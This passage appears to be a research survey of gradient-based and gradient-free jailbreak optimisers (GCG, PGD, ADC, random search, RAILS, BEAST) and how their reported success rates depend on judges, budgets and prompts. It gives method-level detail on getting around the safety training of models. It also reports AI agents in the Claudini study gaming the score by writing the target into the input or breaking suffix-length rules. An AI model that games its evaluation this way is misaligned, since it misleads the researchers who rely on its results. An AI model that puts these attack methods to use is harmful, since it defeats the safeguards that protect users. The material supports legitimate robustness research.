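The behaviours task is more relevant to a model's safety than the strings task, because an attacker who makes a model repeat a given string already knows the string and learns nothing from it. The strings task was also not always harder. GCG did about equally well on both tasks on Llama 2, perhaps because the message in the strings task contained no harmful request for the model to refuse.

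The higher figure of 88% that people often quote for Llama 2 comes from a different experiment, in which Zou and colleagues optimised one suffix for 25 behaviours at once and tested it on the same 25.

### Repeating the result

Researchers have reported very different success rates for GCG on the same model and benchmark. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis list published figures for Llama-2-7B on AdvBench of 88%, 68%, 43%, 33% and 23.7%. They suggest that random choices in the search are a likely cause. The list also mixes experimental designs, since the 88% is for a shared suffix. The matching result for separate searches is 56%, and the other figures fall on both sides of it.

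The choice of judge can make measured success rates vary even more. Cakar and colleagues optimised a shared GCG suffix on Llama 2 for 200 steps and scored the replies with a search for refusal phrases, Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier. The success rate was 76% under the phrase search and zero under the other two. Even without a suffix, the phrase search counted 39% of the replies as successes.

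GCG nevertheless remained one of the strongest attacks for some time. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) compared attacks under the same limit on how unnatural their text could be. Most attacks succeeded less than half the time on safety-trained models, and only GCG and random search kept high success rates.

### Newer open models

Two studies ran GCG on small models released since 2024, and one of them also tested a larger model. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attacked three models with AdvBench requests and averaged ten runs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used GCG as a baseline on two more models, with 22 requests. The table shows success rates measured by a search for refusal phrases and by a model that judged harm.

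| Model | Steps | Refusal phrases | Harm judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 200 | 93.3% | 62.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 200 | 68.7% | 39.9% (GPT-4o) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 200 | not usable | 4.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 250 | 100% | 50.0% (HarmBench) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 250 | 36.4% | 13.6% (HarmBench) |

GCG still works on small models, although its success rates are much lower when measured by the harm judges than by the phrase search. The phrase search could not be used on gpt-oss-20b because the model's reasoning rarely contained a standard refusal phrase. The Gemma 2 figure represents three successes in only 22 requests.

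Dotsinski and Eustratiadis had less success with somewhat larger models. On Llama 3.1 8B and the first Gemma 7B, GCG drew about as many harmful replies as the plain requests did, and all the models they tested had refused more than 93% of the plain requests. They had written their own version of GCG, which stopped early when it made no progress, and they warn that this may have weakened the attack. They also think developers have probably trained newer models against well-known attacks such as GCG.

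In some failures the model agreed and then answered a different question. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) optimised one suffix for 25 requests on Qwen2.5 14B and 32B. The models agreed to help but wrote about other subjects, such as Marvel characters and fitness tips. Their average StrongREJECT scores were 0.049 and 0.026 out of 1, compared with 0.286 for the same attack on Llama 3.1 8B. Zou and colleagues had made the target prefix repeat the request to avoid this kind of failure.

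Outsiders can only try suffixes on the leading commercial models that were made on other models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), such transferred suffixes succeeded less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Searching directly on these two models might produce suffixes that succeed much more often.

### Does size protect a model?

Tan and colleagues concluded from tests on three models that larger models resist GCG better, and suggested that the larger models' loss is harder to optimise. Their evidence cannot separate size from other causes, because the models came from three developers who trained them differently, and only gpt-oss-20b generates reasoning before its answer. The success rate also varied with the type of request. For gpt-oss-20b, it was 12.3% on a set of harmful coding requests, about three times its rate on AdvBench.

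A better test compares models of different sizes from one family. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran GCG on safety-trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They counted only requests that a model had refused before the attack, so the smaller models' weaker refusals did not inflate the results. The attack's success rate fell steadily as model size increased.

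Size alone does not explain this. Howe and colleagues also attacked text classifiers built from models of many sizes, with no safety training. On film reviews, the attack success rate fell from almost 100% on the smallest Pythia model (7.6 million parameters) to under 20% on the largest (about 12 billion). On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another a fiftieth of its size. On judging which of two words was longer, size made no clear difference.

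Howe and colleagues think larger models resist jailbreaks better because they learn more from each example in safety training. When they trained classifiers on attacked examples, the larger ones needed fewer examples to reach the same robustness. This supports the explanation, but they did not compare the Qwen2.5 chat models with and without safety training.

Cakar and colleagues found an even steeper decline within the Gemma 3 family. Success fell from 57.7% on the 1-billion-parameter model to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. They used a continuous variant of GCG and measured success by searching replies for refusal phrases instead of judging harm. The smallest model, with 270 million parameters, scored 100%, but its replies had become incoherent.

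### How much the computing budget matters

Most tests on newer models ran GCG with less computation than Zou and colleagues used. Tan and colleagues ran 200 steps with 100 candidates each, for a total of 20,000 candidates, compared with 256,000 in 2023. Howe and colleagues used half as many free tokens and 128 candidates per step, and stopped at 14 billion parameters because of the cost, although the Qwen2.5 family goes up to 72 billion. Cakar and colleagues likewise say that the larger models resisted at their limited compute budget.

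A low success rate on a small budget says little about a larger one unless researchers know how quickly success rises. Howe and colleagues found that it rose smoothly with computation on their classifiers, and they described the relationship with a straight line on logarithmic scales:

log₁₀[ρ / (1 − ρ)] = a × log₁₀(κ) + b

Here ρ is the success rate, κ is the amount of computation, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the task. The fraction ρ / (1 − ρ) is the odds of success. If a is 1, ten times the computation multiplies the odds by ten.

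The 2023 budget is 12.8 times as large as the one Tan and colleagues used to reach a 4.0% success rate on gpt-oss-20b. If the same kind of line applied to that model, the larger budget would raise success to about 35% with a equal to 1, but only to about 13% with a equal to 0.5. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because the line comes from classifiers and the value of a for gpt-oss-20b is unknown. Testing at several budgets would show whether the model resists the attack or the search stopped too soon.

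## Other gradient methods and how much the gradient helps

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist whole-token swaps. Other methods follow the gradient more directly by letting the search pass through inputs that don't correspond to any text.

### Searching over mixtures of tokens

A continuous relaxation replaces the single token at each position with a weight for every token in the vocabulary. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For example, a position might have weights of 0.6 for "teapot", 0.3 for "kettle" and 0.1 for "mug", and the model's input there is the weighted average of the three embeddings. Because weights can change slightly, the attacker can follow the gradient in small steps, as in an attack on an image. The attacker must eventually replace each mixture with a real token, usually the one with the largest weight.

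Converting a mixture of tokens into single tokens can lose what the search gained. Suppose an even mixture of two tokens brings the loss on the target prefix down to 0.7. The loss might be 3.5 with the first token alone and 3.9 with the second alone, and the attacker has to choose a single token because a text prompt can't contain a mixture.

The damage tends to grow with the distance between the mixture w and the chosen token j:

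distance² = (1 − wⱼ)² + the sum of wᵢ² over all other tokens

The teapot mixture is 0.51 from "teapot". A mixture with weights of 0.98 and 0.02 is only 0.03 from its main token, while one spread evenly over 32,000 tokens is almost 1 from every token. Hu, Yu and colleagues found in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (2024) that unrestricted searches mostly end in widely spread mixtures, and that converting these mixtures to single tokens raises the loss sharply.

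Two earlier methods, GBDA and PEZ, handle this problem differently. GBDA draws random mixtures that lie close to single tokens, but the underlying weights can stay spread over many tokens, so different draws may give different text. PEZ converts its suffix into real tokens before every run of the model.

Both methods scored at or near zero in most of the 2023 tests by Zou and colleagues. Unlucky starting points probably don't explain these scores, because each method optimised 16 random starts for each target and kept the best result.

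### Relaxations that survive conversion

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, had more success with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack on image classifiers. After each gradient step, PGD adjusts the weights so that they are non-negative and add up to 1 again, which sets many of them to zero. It also limits how widely the weight at each position can spread, as measured by the Gini index:

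Gini index = 1 − Σ wᵢ²

The index is 0 when one token has all the weight, 0.5 for an even split between two tokens and 0.9 for an even split between ten. PGD also measures the loss of the converted text throughout the search and keeps the version with the lowest loss, so it selects its result by how well the real tokens work rather than the mixture.

With 60 seconds per request on Vicuna, PGD succeeded on 87% of requests, GCG on 83% and GBDA on 40%, counting any response without a refusal phrase as a success. The gap between PGD and GCG is small enough to be due to chance. Geisler and colleagues also tried 128 configurations of PGD on this model but report no similar tuning for GCG. They tuned GBDA as well, which may explain why it scored so much higher than the 4% it got in 2023.

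Hu and colleagues' method, adaptive dense-to-sparse constrained optimisation (ADC), gradually tightens the limit on how many tokens can be mixed at each position. It starts with weight spread across the vocabulary and allows fewer tokens as the model predicts more of the target prefix correctly, so little is lost when the mixtures are converted to single tokens. They compared this approach with fixed limits.

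| Tokens allowed at each position | Success on Vicuna | Success on Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Adaptive | 99.8% | 96.2% |

A limit of one token removes the benefit of mixing. With a limit of three, the mixtures on Llama 2 were presumably too far from real text to still work after conversion.

GCG succeeded on 53.8% of the same Llama 2 requests, using slightly more computation. ADC's lead may come partly from having more chances to succeed. ADC ran 16 searches of up to 5,000 steps, tested the converted suffix at every step and stopped at the first success, so it had up to 80,000 attempts per request. GCG adopts only 500 suffixes in a full run.

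ADC also lost its lead on Llama 2 when the model had to reproduce an exact string. It succeeded on 32.6% of the strings, compared with 41.3% for GCG. On Zephyr, another open model, ADC succeeded on 92.9% and GCG on 52.4%. Continuous relaxations can therefore match or beat GCG, but the better method depends on the model and the task.

### What the variants of GCG change

Most later work kept GCG's basic loop and changed one or two parts of it. The variants fall into four classes, depending on whether they change the compute needed to test candidates, the choice of candidates, the breadth of the search or the loss.

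Some variants save computation by testing fewer candidates on the target model. In *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used the much smaller GPT-2 to filter out unpromising candidates. On Llama 2, this made each step 3.5 times faster, and the success rate rose from 69% to 81%. They suggest that the extra randomness helped the search. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) later reported success rates of 56% for this method and 54% for GCG, so the speed gain is better supported than the gain in success.

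Xu and colleagues themselves changed the choice of candidates. GCG's ranking rests on HotFlip's estimate, which is a product of three quantities:

estimated fall in loss = size of gradient × distance moved × cos θ

GCG scores a token swap by multiplying the size of the gradient, the distance between the old and new tokens' embeddings, and the cosine of θ, the angle between that move and the direction in which the loss falls fastest. With a gradient of size 1, a token at distance 4 with a cosine of 0.3 scores 1.2, while a token at distance 1 with a cosine of 0.9 scores 0.9. GCG therefore ranks the distant token higher, even though its direction is worse and the estimate is usually less reliable over long distances. *TAO-Attack* instead gives priority to the direction of the move.

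The method succeeded on every request on Llama 2, while GCG succeeded on 54%. But Xu and colleagues also changed the loss, and another GCG variant in their comparison scored 100% too, so the result does not show how much the new ranking contributed.

Other variants broaden the search, because a greedy search can commit early to a suffix that no single swap will improve much. In *Breadth Beats Depth*, Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) divided the usual 500 steps among several short runs and continued the most promising ones. The success rate of a shared suffix on Llama 2 rose from 43.7% to 78.7%. Some of the gain came from a new rule for choosing between suffixes, since success was only 55.0% or 65.2% when they applied the rule at just one of the two points where it was needed. The result needs independent replication, because one supplementary table has a note that its standard deviations are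 placeholders.

Geisler and colleagues changed the loss in 2025 by introducing a judge-based objective. In their tests of its parts on Llama 3 8B, adding one randomly sampled reply to the fixed target prefix left the success rate almost unchanged, at 36%. The rate rose to 56% when the search could also reuse harmful replies that the model had already given, and to 73% when it included the model's most likely reply as well. Most of the gain over ordinary GCG therefore came from targeting replies the model was already likely to give.

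### Random swaps and approximate gradients

A GCG step uses the gradient of its objective to propose candidate swaps, then uses the objective's exact value to choose which one to keep. Geisler and colleagues varied these two stages independently on Llama 3 8B. They proposed swaps at random or from the gradient of either the affirmative-start objective or the judge-based objective, then selected the best candidate using one of the two objectives.

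| Source of the swaps | Selected by affirmative start | Selected by judge-based objective |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Worst in this column | Worst in this column, but far better than ordinary GCG |
| Affirmative-start gradient | Ordinary GCG | Strong |
| Judge-based gradient | Better than ordinary GCG | Full new method |

The gradient helps, since random swaps did worst under both selection rules. Yet random swaps selected by the judge-based objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin, so on this model the selection rule mattered more than the source of candidates. Geisler and colleagues suggest this is because each step tested 512 varied candidates, which left plenty to choose from.

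A low success rate for ordinary GCG is weak evidence that its optimiser failed, because the optimiser may have optimised its objective well without this leading to harmful replies. Similarly, a new attack may have a high success rate because of a better objective rather than a better search.

The experiment does not show that random swaps are as efficient as guided ones. The random version had a better objective than ordinary GCG, and it also used more computing time, because selecting by the judge-based objective takes more computation per step.

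In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) asked how accurate the gradient needs to be. They trained a simple linear model to predict the gradient from the target model's internal state, which removed the backward pass during the attack. They kept the rest of GCG the same, including the exact check of each candidate. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests.

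| Model | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient | Random suffix, no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 49.4% | 50.9% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 17.2% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.0% | 4.4% | not compared here |

The exact and predicted gradients did about equally well, with overlapping margins of error. The predicted version produced suffixes roughly 1.5 to 3 times as fast. GCG seems to need only a rough estimate of which token swaps are promising, which is the assumption behind its design.

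These results do not mean that an attacker can do without gradients. Ciosek and colleagues trained their predictor on real gradients from GCG runs, so they still needed the weights. For their random baseline, they picked one suffix per request and submitted it without search. A closer test would keep the selection step and randomise only the proposals, as Geisler and colleagues did.

The gradient seems to matter more when the target is harder to reach. On the random-token targets in *Claudini*, GCG had an average loss of 4.43, while four gradient-free methods had average losses between 10.51 and 15.73 with the same amount of computation. Every token had to be right, as with AdvBench's harmful strings, which leaves a search few ways to succeed by chance. The test also removed features that some of the gradient-free methods rely on in real attacks, so it measures how well they optimise rather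 than how dangerous they are.

### Comparing methods on equal terms

A step takes much longer in some methods than in others. On Vicuna, PGD completed 28.2 steps per second and GCG 0.3, so running both for the same number of steps would have given GCG almost a hundred times as much computing time. Running time is a better measure, but it depends on the hardware and on how many requests the attacker processes together. Researchers therefore often count the model runs or arithmetic operations that each method needs.

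Even this count involves a choice. Hu and colleagues treat a backward pass as costing the same as a forward pass:

GCG: 500 steps × (512 candidates + 1 forward + 1 backward) = 257,000 passes

ADC: 16 searches × 5,000 steps × (2 forward + 1 backward) = 240,000 passes

On this basis, ADC used 93% of GCG's computation. *Claudini* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, which gives totals of 257,500 for GCG and 320,000 for ADC, so ADC used 24% more. The lower count for a backward pass is reasonable for an attack that needs gradients only for the input, but the choice of count can change which method appears to have used more computation.

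The number of free tokens has to match too, because more free tokens give the search more ways to lower the loss. In the 2025 comparison by Geisler and colleagues, GCG controlled 20 tokens after the request, while PGD controlled 25 before it and 25 after it. PGD succeeded more often on Llama 3 with the affirmative-start objective (57% against 35%), but its 30 extra tokens may explain part of the difference.

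Tuning can also distort a comparison, because researchers usually tune a new method but run older ones with their published defaults. *Claudini* tuned 25 existing methods with Optuna, a program that searches for good settings automatically. GCG's average loss fell from 4.43 to 3.26, which matched *TAO-Attack*'s ranking method on its default settings and was close to the 3.23 of the best untuned method. When a variant beats untuned GCG, the improvement may therefore come from better settings rather than a better algorithm.

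Tuned settings do not always carry over to other models. Optuna tuned every method on Qwen2.5 7B, where it reduced ADC's loss from 8.62 to 5.24. On Llama 2, the same settings raised ADC's loss from 6.63 to 10.89.

### Optimisers written by AI agents

*Claudini* mainly tested whether AI agents could design better optimisers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the code and results of 33 published methods. The agent repeatedly proposed a new method, implemented it, ran it and used the result to plan its next attempt. Each run had a fixed computing budget and 15 free tokens, and the target was a sequence of ten random tokens.

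The agent ran 100 experiments, moving from Qwen2.5 7B to Llama 2 7B and then Gemma 7B. On the Qwen targets used during development, its best method had about a tenth of the loss of the best tuned baseline. The next table compares the methods on new targets. Its tuned baseline is I-GCG, a GCG variant that had the lowest average loss after tuning.

| Model | GCG, default settings | Best tuned baseline | Agent's method |
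|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.62 | 2.24 | 0.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.15 | 3.16 | 4.49 |
| Gemma 7B | 5.04 | 3.27 | 2.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.55 | 2.01 | 0.77 |
| Average | 4.43 | 2.51 | 1.85 |

The agent's method had the lowest average, but its lead was much smaller than on Qwen alone. On Llama 2, it did worse than GCG with default settings, even though the agent had used that model during development. Its strong result on Llama 3, which the agent had not used during development, suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from fitting particular models.

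The methods that reached lower loss on random targets also produced more successful attacks in a separate test. The researchers used prompt injection to try to make a 70-billion-parameter model output one harmless word. The model's developers had trained it to resist prompt injection. The agent's best method succeeded on all 50 test cases, and the best tuned baseline succeeded on 82% of them.

Most of the progress came from combining parts of published methods and adjusting their settings. New ideas were rare, and most were ways to restart a search that had stopped improving. The agent also depended heavily on the earlier work. Its best loss on the Qwen development targets was 2.12 when it began with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library.

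Agents sometimes lowered the score without improving the optimiser. An agent running GPT-5.5 noticed that the input was longer than the target, so it started the search with the target already written into the input. This gave a loss of 0.04 on new targets, lower than any legitimate method, and the researchers excluded it from the main comparison. In another experiment, Claude stopped finding real improvements and began using longer suffixes than the rules allowed, trying many random starting points and reusing the best suffixes from earlier runs. Its reported loss fell sharply, but the changes did not help on new targets.

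## Random search without gradients

Random search makes a random change to an input, keeps the change if a score improves, and repeats. Leonard Rastrigin analysed the method in 1963 in work on control systems. It had worked well against image classifiers but poorly on text, where random character changes did worse than HotFlip's guided ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues applied it to safety-trained language models in 2024.

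### How the search works

The attack scores each suffix by the log-probability that the first token of the reply is "Sure". Each step replaces a few neighbouring tokens at a random place in the suffix and runs the model once. The search keeps the new suffix if the log-probability has gone up and otherwise goes back to the old one.

Suppose a user again asks for a limerick about a teapot, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.02.

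| Step | Probability of "Sure" | Log-probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.020 | −3.91 | |
| 1 | 0.015 | −4.20 | Reject |
| 2 | 0.040 | −3.22 | Accept |
| 3 | 0.030 | −3.51 | Reject |
| 4 | 0.100 | −2.30 | Accept |

The suffix tried at step 3 scores higher than the original, but the search rejects it because it scores lower than the one accepted at step 2. The accepted suffix's score can therefore never fall, whereas a GCG step can increase the loss.

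Andriushchenko and colleagues allowed up to ten starts per request, each with up to 10,000 steps, although one start was usually enough. That is at most 100,000 runs of the model, compared with 256,000 in the original GCG experiments. For Llama 3 8B, 4,000 steps took about 21 minutes on one A100 chip.

The speed of the search depends on how often a random change improves the score. If one change in 20 does, an improvement takes 20 steps on average, and if only one in 2,000 does, it takes 2,000. A gradient reduces the number of steps by identifying changes that are more likely to help. Raising the probability of one common word is also much easier than eliciting the ten random tokens targeted in *Claudini*, where gradient-free methods did far worse than GCG.

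Random search requires output probabilities but not weights or gradients, and it uses less memory than GCG because it has no backward pass. It can run against a commercial service that reports log-probabilities, as OpenAI's did from December 2023, but not against one that returns only text.

A suffix can make "Sure" likely by changing the subject, a weakness of one-token scores that Zou and colleagues had pointed out. Andriushchenko and colleagues placed the request inside a hand-written prompt, which they kept fixed during the search, to shape the rest of the reply. Very long suffixes still often led the model to open with "Sure" and then answer an unrelated request.

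Long suffixes also reached worse scores on average in a test on Gemma 7B with 1,000 steps. Extra tokens only add options, so the best possible score should not get worse. The search evidently had more trouble finding good suffixes in the larger space.

### What each part contributed

The full attack combines a hand-written prompt, random search, and what Andriushchenko and colleagues call self-transfer. For self-transfer, they ran the search on an easier request and used the successful suffix as the starting point for harder ones.

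They tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests that other researchers had selected to be distinct from one another. GPT-4 judged each reply on a scale from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. They adapted the attack to each model but not to each request.

| Model | Prompt alone | Prompt and random search | Prompt, search and earlier suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
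| Gemma 7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |

The paper's text gives 48% instead of 50% for the search on Llama 2, a difference of one request.

The search was necessary on both Llama models, where the prompt alone never worked. On Llama 3, adding the search to the prompt was enough. On Llama 2, half of the final success rate depended on the starting suffix. The GPT-4 Turbo results don't show how much the search contributed by itself, because the rise from 28% to 96% reflects both the search and a better starting suffix.

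On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the full attack's success rate was 100% according to GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, 90% according to a search for refusal phrases, and 88% according to Llama Guard 2. GPT-4 wrongly gave the top score to replies from Claude 2.1 that agreed to help but supplied only an empty outline. Andriushchenko and colleagues saw this error often only with Claude 2.1.

### How much the prompt and the starting suffix explain

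The 100% figures may be due in large part to the prompt people wrote and the good starting point they chose before the search began. This is the main objection to taking the figures as evidence that random search is a powerful optimiser.

On several models, the prompt alone worked so often that random search could add little. The prompt succeeded on every request to Nemotron-4 340B, as it had with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and on 98% of requests to Vicuna 13B, 90% to Phi-3 Mini and 70% to Mistral 7B. Andriushchenko and colleagues thought that most of these models had probably not been trained against even simple jailbreaks.

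On GPT-4o, the success of both the prompt alone and random search depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The standard prompt scored 0%, and adding random search did not improve this significantly. A prompt rewritten for GPT-4o scored 72% by itself, and adding random search and an earlier suffix raised this to 100%.

A second prompt of a different design had a similar effect on Llama-2-Chat-7B. With random search and an earlier suffix, its attack success rate was 76% as judged by GPT-4, compared with 100% for the main prompt. The rate was only 16% when measured by checking for refusal phrases, so the real gap between the two prompts may be larger.

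The prompt also helps the search get started. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not consider OpenAI's limit of 20 reported tokens a serious obstacle, because a prompt can often bring "Sure" into the list. Some of the search's apparent benefit may therefore depend on the prompt making the score for "Sure" visible.

The published results don't include tests of random search without a hand-written prompt, or of an earlier suffix reused without further search, so nobody can assign each part a fixed share of the success. On Llama 2, the prompt contributes nothing when tested on its own, but it might still be essential to the full attack.

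In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) tested random search without a hand-written prompt on the same Llama 2 model. With at most 25,000 queries per request, the search drew harmful replies to 26% of 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by two people. This is about half the rate that Andriushchenko and colleagues got with their prompt. The two studies used different budgets, judges and scores, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference.

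In one experiment, an improved version of GCG ran without gradients, testing random swaps instead of shortlisted ones. After 1,000 steps on Llama 2, it made the model produce the target string on 78% of requests, compared with 94% for the improved version with gradients and 56% for the original GCG. Most of the improvement over the original came from correcting the format of the target string, which alone raised GCG's rate to 76%. This correction probably explains why the random version beat the original GCG. These figures count exact matches to the target string, not harmful replies.

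In the experiments by Andriushchenko and colleagues, most requests took fewer than 200 steps when the search began from a suffix found earlier. This count leaves out the work of finding that suffix. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* argues that ready-made prompts and suffixes hide how much computation an attack needs, since an attacker who looked up finished jailbreaks in a table would appear to use none. It adds that developers are likely to train newer models against such text, which would make the attack short-lived.

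The hidden computation need not be large. If the first search took 10,000 steps and each of the 49 later ones took 200, the average over all 50 requests would be 396 steps. But nobody has counted the time people spent writing and adapting the prompts, which may account for more of the total effort.

Other researchers have confirmed that combining the hand-written prompt with random search works. The N-gram study reimplemented the attack and tested it on 300 HarmBench requests and ten open models, with a safety instruction in every system prompt and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. The attack succeeded on 89% of requests on average, compared with 28% for GCG. GCG had no hand-written prompt, so the gap is weak evidence about which search is better. On Vicuna 13B, the suffixes contained the same small set of token pairs for nearly every request, which suggests that little searching was needed.

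Gemma 7B was the most resistant model in that study, with an attack success rate of 46%. The search quickly made the target token likely, but the model often refused immediately after writing it. This happened only with the safety instruction in place. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported 100% on the same model, but they tested it without that instruction, so it was less protected.

### Searching with neither gradients nor a hand-written prompt

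*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) tests whether random search can match GCG without a hand-written prompt. Its method, RAILS, starts from random text and uses only the model's output probabilities.

In its basic form, RAILS succeeded on 42% of HarmBench requests on Llama 2 7B, and GCG succeeded on 45%. Both used 20-token suffixes and tested about 250,000 candidates per request. The margins of error were 4 and 5 points, so there was no clear difference in success rate between random and gradient-guided search.

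The full method reached a success rate of 80%. Nurlanov and colleagues had also changed the loss to put more weight on matching the target from the first token onwards, but the success rate was still 77% without this change. Most of the gain came from saving the candidates tested during the search and choosing among them afterwards. The saved set included suffixes from different stages of the search as well as those with the lowest loss, and a judge model filtered them by the replies they produced.

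This is consistent with the evidence that a low loss is a poor predictor of harmful replies. It doesn't show that gradients are useless, because the comparison didn't include a similar selection from GCG's saved candidates, which might have improved GCG's results just as much.

The next table sets the Llama-2-7B results side by side. The limits are per request and exclude any earlier search for a starting suffix.

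| Study and method | Hand-written prompt | Query limit | Judge | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sitawarin and colleagues | No | 25,000 | People | 26% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, basic search | No | 250,000 | Classifier | 42% |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, full method | No | 250,000 | Classifier | 80% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, fresh start | Yes | 100,000 | GPT-4 | 50% |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, earlier suffix | Yes | 100,000 | GPT-4 | 100% |

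The rows use different requests and judges, so small gaps between them mean little. Still, random search works on this model without a human-written prompt, though it needs more queries.

With a larger budget, RAILS reached 90.2% on Llama 2, 92.7% on Llama 3 and 100% on Vicuna, Qwen 7B and Baichuan2. The percentages suggest a test set of 41 requests. Nurlanov and colleagues compare the 90.2% with 82% for the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues. They took the 82% from the N-gram study, which used 300 requests, so RAILS's lead is uncertain.

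The average number of steps before the first success ranged from 12 on Vicuna to 173 on Llama 2. Each step tested 1,024 candidates, so the Llama 2 average amounts to about 177,000 candidates. The suffixes often resembled tricks that people had already found by hand, such as role-play and unusual formatting, even though the search started from random text.

All five target models date from 2024 or earlier. Nurlanov and colleagues tested RAILS against a filter that blocks unnatural text, and it succeeded on 38% of requests on Llama 2. The filter's threshold was strict enough to also block 5% of real user prompts. They did not test moderation services or separate models that screen requests and replies, and they list the large number of queries as another limitation. The results are good evidence of what the search can do, but they don't establish how current models would respond to it.

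### Noise in reported probabilities

Random search compares two scores at every step, so it works best when the same input always gets the same score. Commercial services do not guarantee this. Andriushchenko and colleagues sent the same query to GPT-4 Turbo 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed randomness, and the log-probabilities of the first token still varied.

Suppose each reported log-probability has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new suffix is truly better than the current one by 0.05. If the search measures both suffixes once, the difference between the readings has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. If the errors are normally distributed, the search will reject the better suffix 36% of the time because it looks worse. It will accept a suffix that is worse by 0.05 equally often.

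Readings that are too high by chance cause a further problem if the search stores the best score it has seen. For example, a suffix with a true log-probability of −2.30 might get a reading of −2.10. The search would then reject a better suffix that is correctly measured at −2.20, and could keep rejecting real improvements for a long time. Averaging repeated queries reduces the error, but halving it takes four times as many queries.

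Andriushchenko and colleagues say that noise in the model's outputs made the search less effective, but the full attack succeeded on 96% of requests on GPT-4 Turbo. Sitawarin and colleagues thought the noise had an insignificant effect on their results. Their attacks on OpenAI's service targeted GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they generally detected between 1 and 10 inconsistencies per run. They noticed that the service's answers varied less when the most likely token was much more likely than the next one.

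Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and search methods. Noise is most harmful when improvements are small, and a search that makes large gains early can tolerate it. Neither study compared success rates with and without noise, so the size of the effect is unknown.

### A contest with a reward model as the objective

Random search only needs to compare scores, so it can also optimise a score that has no usable gradient. For example, *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 contest that used five Llama 2 models. The organisers had trained the models to refuse harmful requests unless a secret string, called a trojan, followed the request. For each model, contestants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible.

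A reward model scored how safe each reply was, and the objective was to make the total as low as possible:

minimise Σ r(qᵢ, reply to qᵢ followed by the string)

Here qᵢ is a request and r is the reward model's score. The objective is computed over whole replies to many requests, with no target prefix. A contestant could not compute the gradient of the reward with respect to the string, but random search needed only the generated replies and their scores.

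Andriushchenko and colleagues won the contest with random search, but first had to shrink the search space. Llama 2's vocabulary allows about 3 × 10²² strings of just five tokens. The contest models all came from the same base model, so the team looked for tokens whose embeddings differed most between them, on the theory that training with the trojan had changed those embeddings. This left between 33 and 62 candidate tokens for four of the models and 480 for the fifth. With 62 tokens, there are about 900 million five-token strings.

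The winning total was −33.4, compared with −37.7 for the real trojans and 12.0 with no added string. The runner-up, who used the same idea to narrow the tokens but searched differently, scored −29.7, and the third-placed team scored −20.4. Knowing which tokens to try seems to have mattered more than the search method. Rando and colleagues point out that a defender looking for trojans would rarely have several models from the same base to compare.

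The winning entry also used gradients on some models to narrow the choice of tokens. One string found this way produced worse replies than the real trojan, though the two shared no tokens. In a separate evaluation without gradient guidance, random search still came first, with a score of −30.2 against −29.2.

### Genetic and beam search

Random search keeps one suffix and improves it by random changes alone. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of texts. In each round, it combines parts of the best ones, adds random changes and selects the next population by score. Combining texts can bring together useful pieces that arose separately, but the algorithm has to score the whole population each round.

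AutoDAN, a genetic attack from 2023, recombines pieces of human-written jailbreaks, so its results are more readable than a random suffix. It therefore depends on human writing as much as the attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues does. In the trojan contest, the third-placed team's genetic algorithm combined and shuffled its five best strings. The largest improvements came from running GCG on those strings, so the contest provides little evidence that recombination works well by itself.

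Beam search also keeps several texts, but it doesn't combine them. HotFlip used it to choose a sequence of edits. BEAST, from *Fast Adversarial Attacks on Language Models In One GPU Minute* (2024), uses it to build a suffix token by token, drawing candidates from a language model's predictions and keeping the best partial suffixes at each step. This makes the attack fast and the suffixes relatively natural. Under budgets of one or two minutes on a single GPU, BEAST had the highest success rate of the attacks compared. With no time limit, a version of AutoDAN did slightly better.

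The speed advantage did not carry over to well-protected models. The table gives success rates from the N-gram study, in which BEAST ran for longer than its original one-minute limit.

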